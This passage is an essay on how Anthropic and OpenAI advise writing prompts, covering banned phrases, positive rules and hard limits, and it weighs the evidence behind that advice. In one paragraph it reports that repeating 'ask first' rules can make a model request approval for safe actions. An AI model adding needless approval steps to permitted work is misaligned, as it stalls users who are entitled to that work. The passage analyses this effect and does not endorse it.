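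Anthropic also recommends giving reasons. It rates "NEVER use ellipses" as less effective than a prompt that keeps the ban but explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Anthropic does something similar in the system prompt for its own Claude apps, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. It tells Claude Fable 5.1 to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and explains that such words come across as disingenuous.

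Willison also found Claude copying from that prompt. The prompt includes a sample conversation in which a parent wants a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner, and Claude declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the same request, Claude replied in nearly the same words and drew the axolotl. This was a single trial with the exact request from the example, and the copied answer was one Anthropic wanted. But it shows that even a strong model can closely follow an answer in its context.

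Anthropic has since replaced some of its bans with positive rules. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes changes to the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default and never to write long ones. The new one tells it to match the surrounding code, including how heavily commented it is. Anthropic says the old rules were wrong for some users and conflicted with other instructions, and that newer models have better judgement. It doesn't suggest that the bans made Claude write more comments.

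Bans can also suppress too much. Anthropic warns that its long formatting prompt may remove useful structure from the answers of Fable 5.1, which already uses less formatting than earlier models.

### OpenAI's advice on hard limits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and actions that should never happen. For judgement calls, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends explaining how to choose.

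OpenAI's advice for the next model, in *Using GPT-5.6*, adds that developers should keep hard limits but state each one only once, because repeating "ask first" or "do not mutate" can make the model request approval for safe actions. This resembles over-refusal, but here the prompt causes it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* reports that OpenAI's guide for everyday users suggests one or two firm rules, such as "Prepare the message as a draft. Don't send it." This example puts the right action beside the wrong one.

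GPT-6 Astra tends to repeat stock phrases, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also offers a prompt that forbids some by name, including "delve", "genuinely" and "Bottom Line:". The prompt bans contrasts of the form "X, not Y" when the user hasn't asked about Y, and asks for plain verbs and direct statements. OpenAI presents it as a starting point and tells developers to test it on their own work, but publishes no figures on how often the phrases appear with and without it.

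For serious risks, a ban in the prompt may not be enough, even if the model usually obeys it. Anthropic provides instructions that forbid Claude to send payments, but warns that they don't enforce anything. If an agent must never send payments, Anthropic recommends giving it no tool that can move money. Withholding the tool works whether or not the model follows the instructions, as did the software that blocked forbidden words in the Taboo experiment.

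### What the advice is worth as evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI have evidence from wide use and internal tests, so their advice deserves some weight. But they rarely publish the comparisons behind it, and the results they release combine several changes. OpenAI reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests. Those prompts could differ in their repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from changes to negative wording. Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's prompt with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. But it removed examples and repetition along with bans, and coding evaluations may not measure whether a program's comments suit its owner.

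Some of the advice comes without figures. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says a short instruction to be brief works as well as a list of every unwanted habit. But another sample prompt in the same guide, for agents working without supervision, quotes "Want me to…?" and "Shall I…?" as questions to avoid.

The companies' continued use of such lists is modest evidence that banning a common phrase by name doesn't usually make current models use it more. Developers ban a phrase because they have seen it too often, so they would probably notice if it then became more frequent. Their continued use of the lists provides little evidence about rare phrases, where an increase is easier to miss.

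The preference for positive instructions is weaker evidence that banning a phrase primes the model to produce it, because positive instructions may just be clearer. A company could separate these effects by running the same tasks with no instruction, with a ban that names the phrase, with a positive instruction that doesn't name it, and with both instructions. It could then publish how often the phrase appears in each case.
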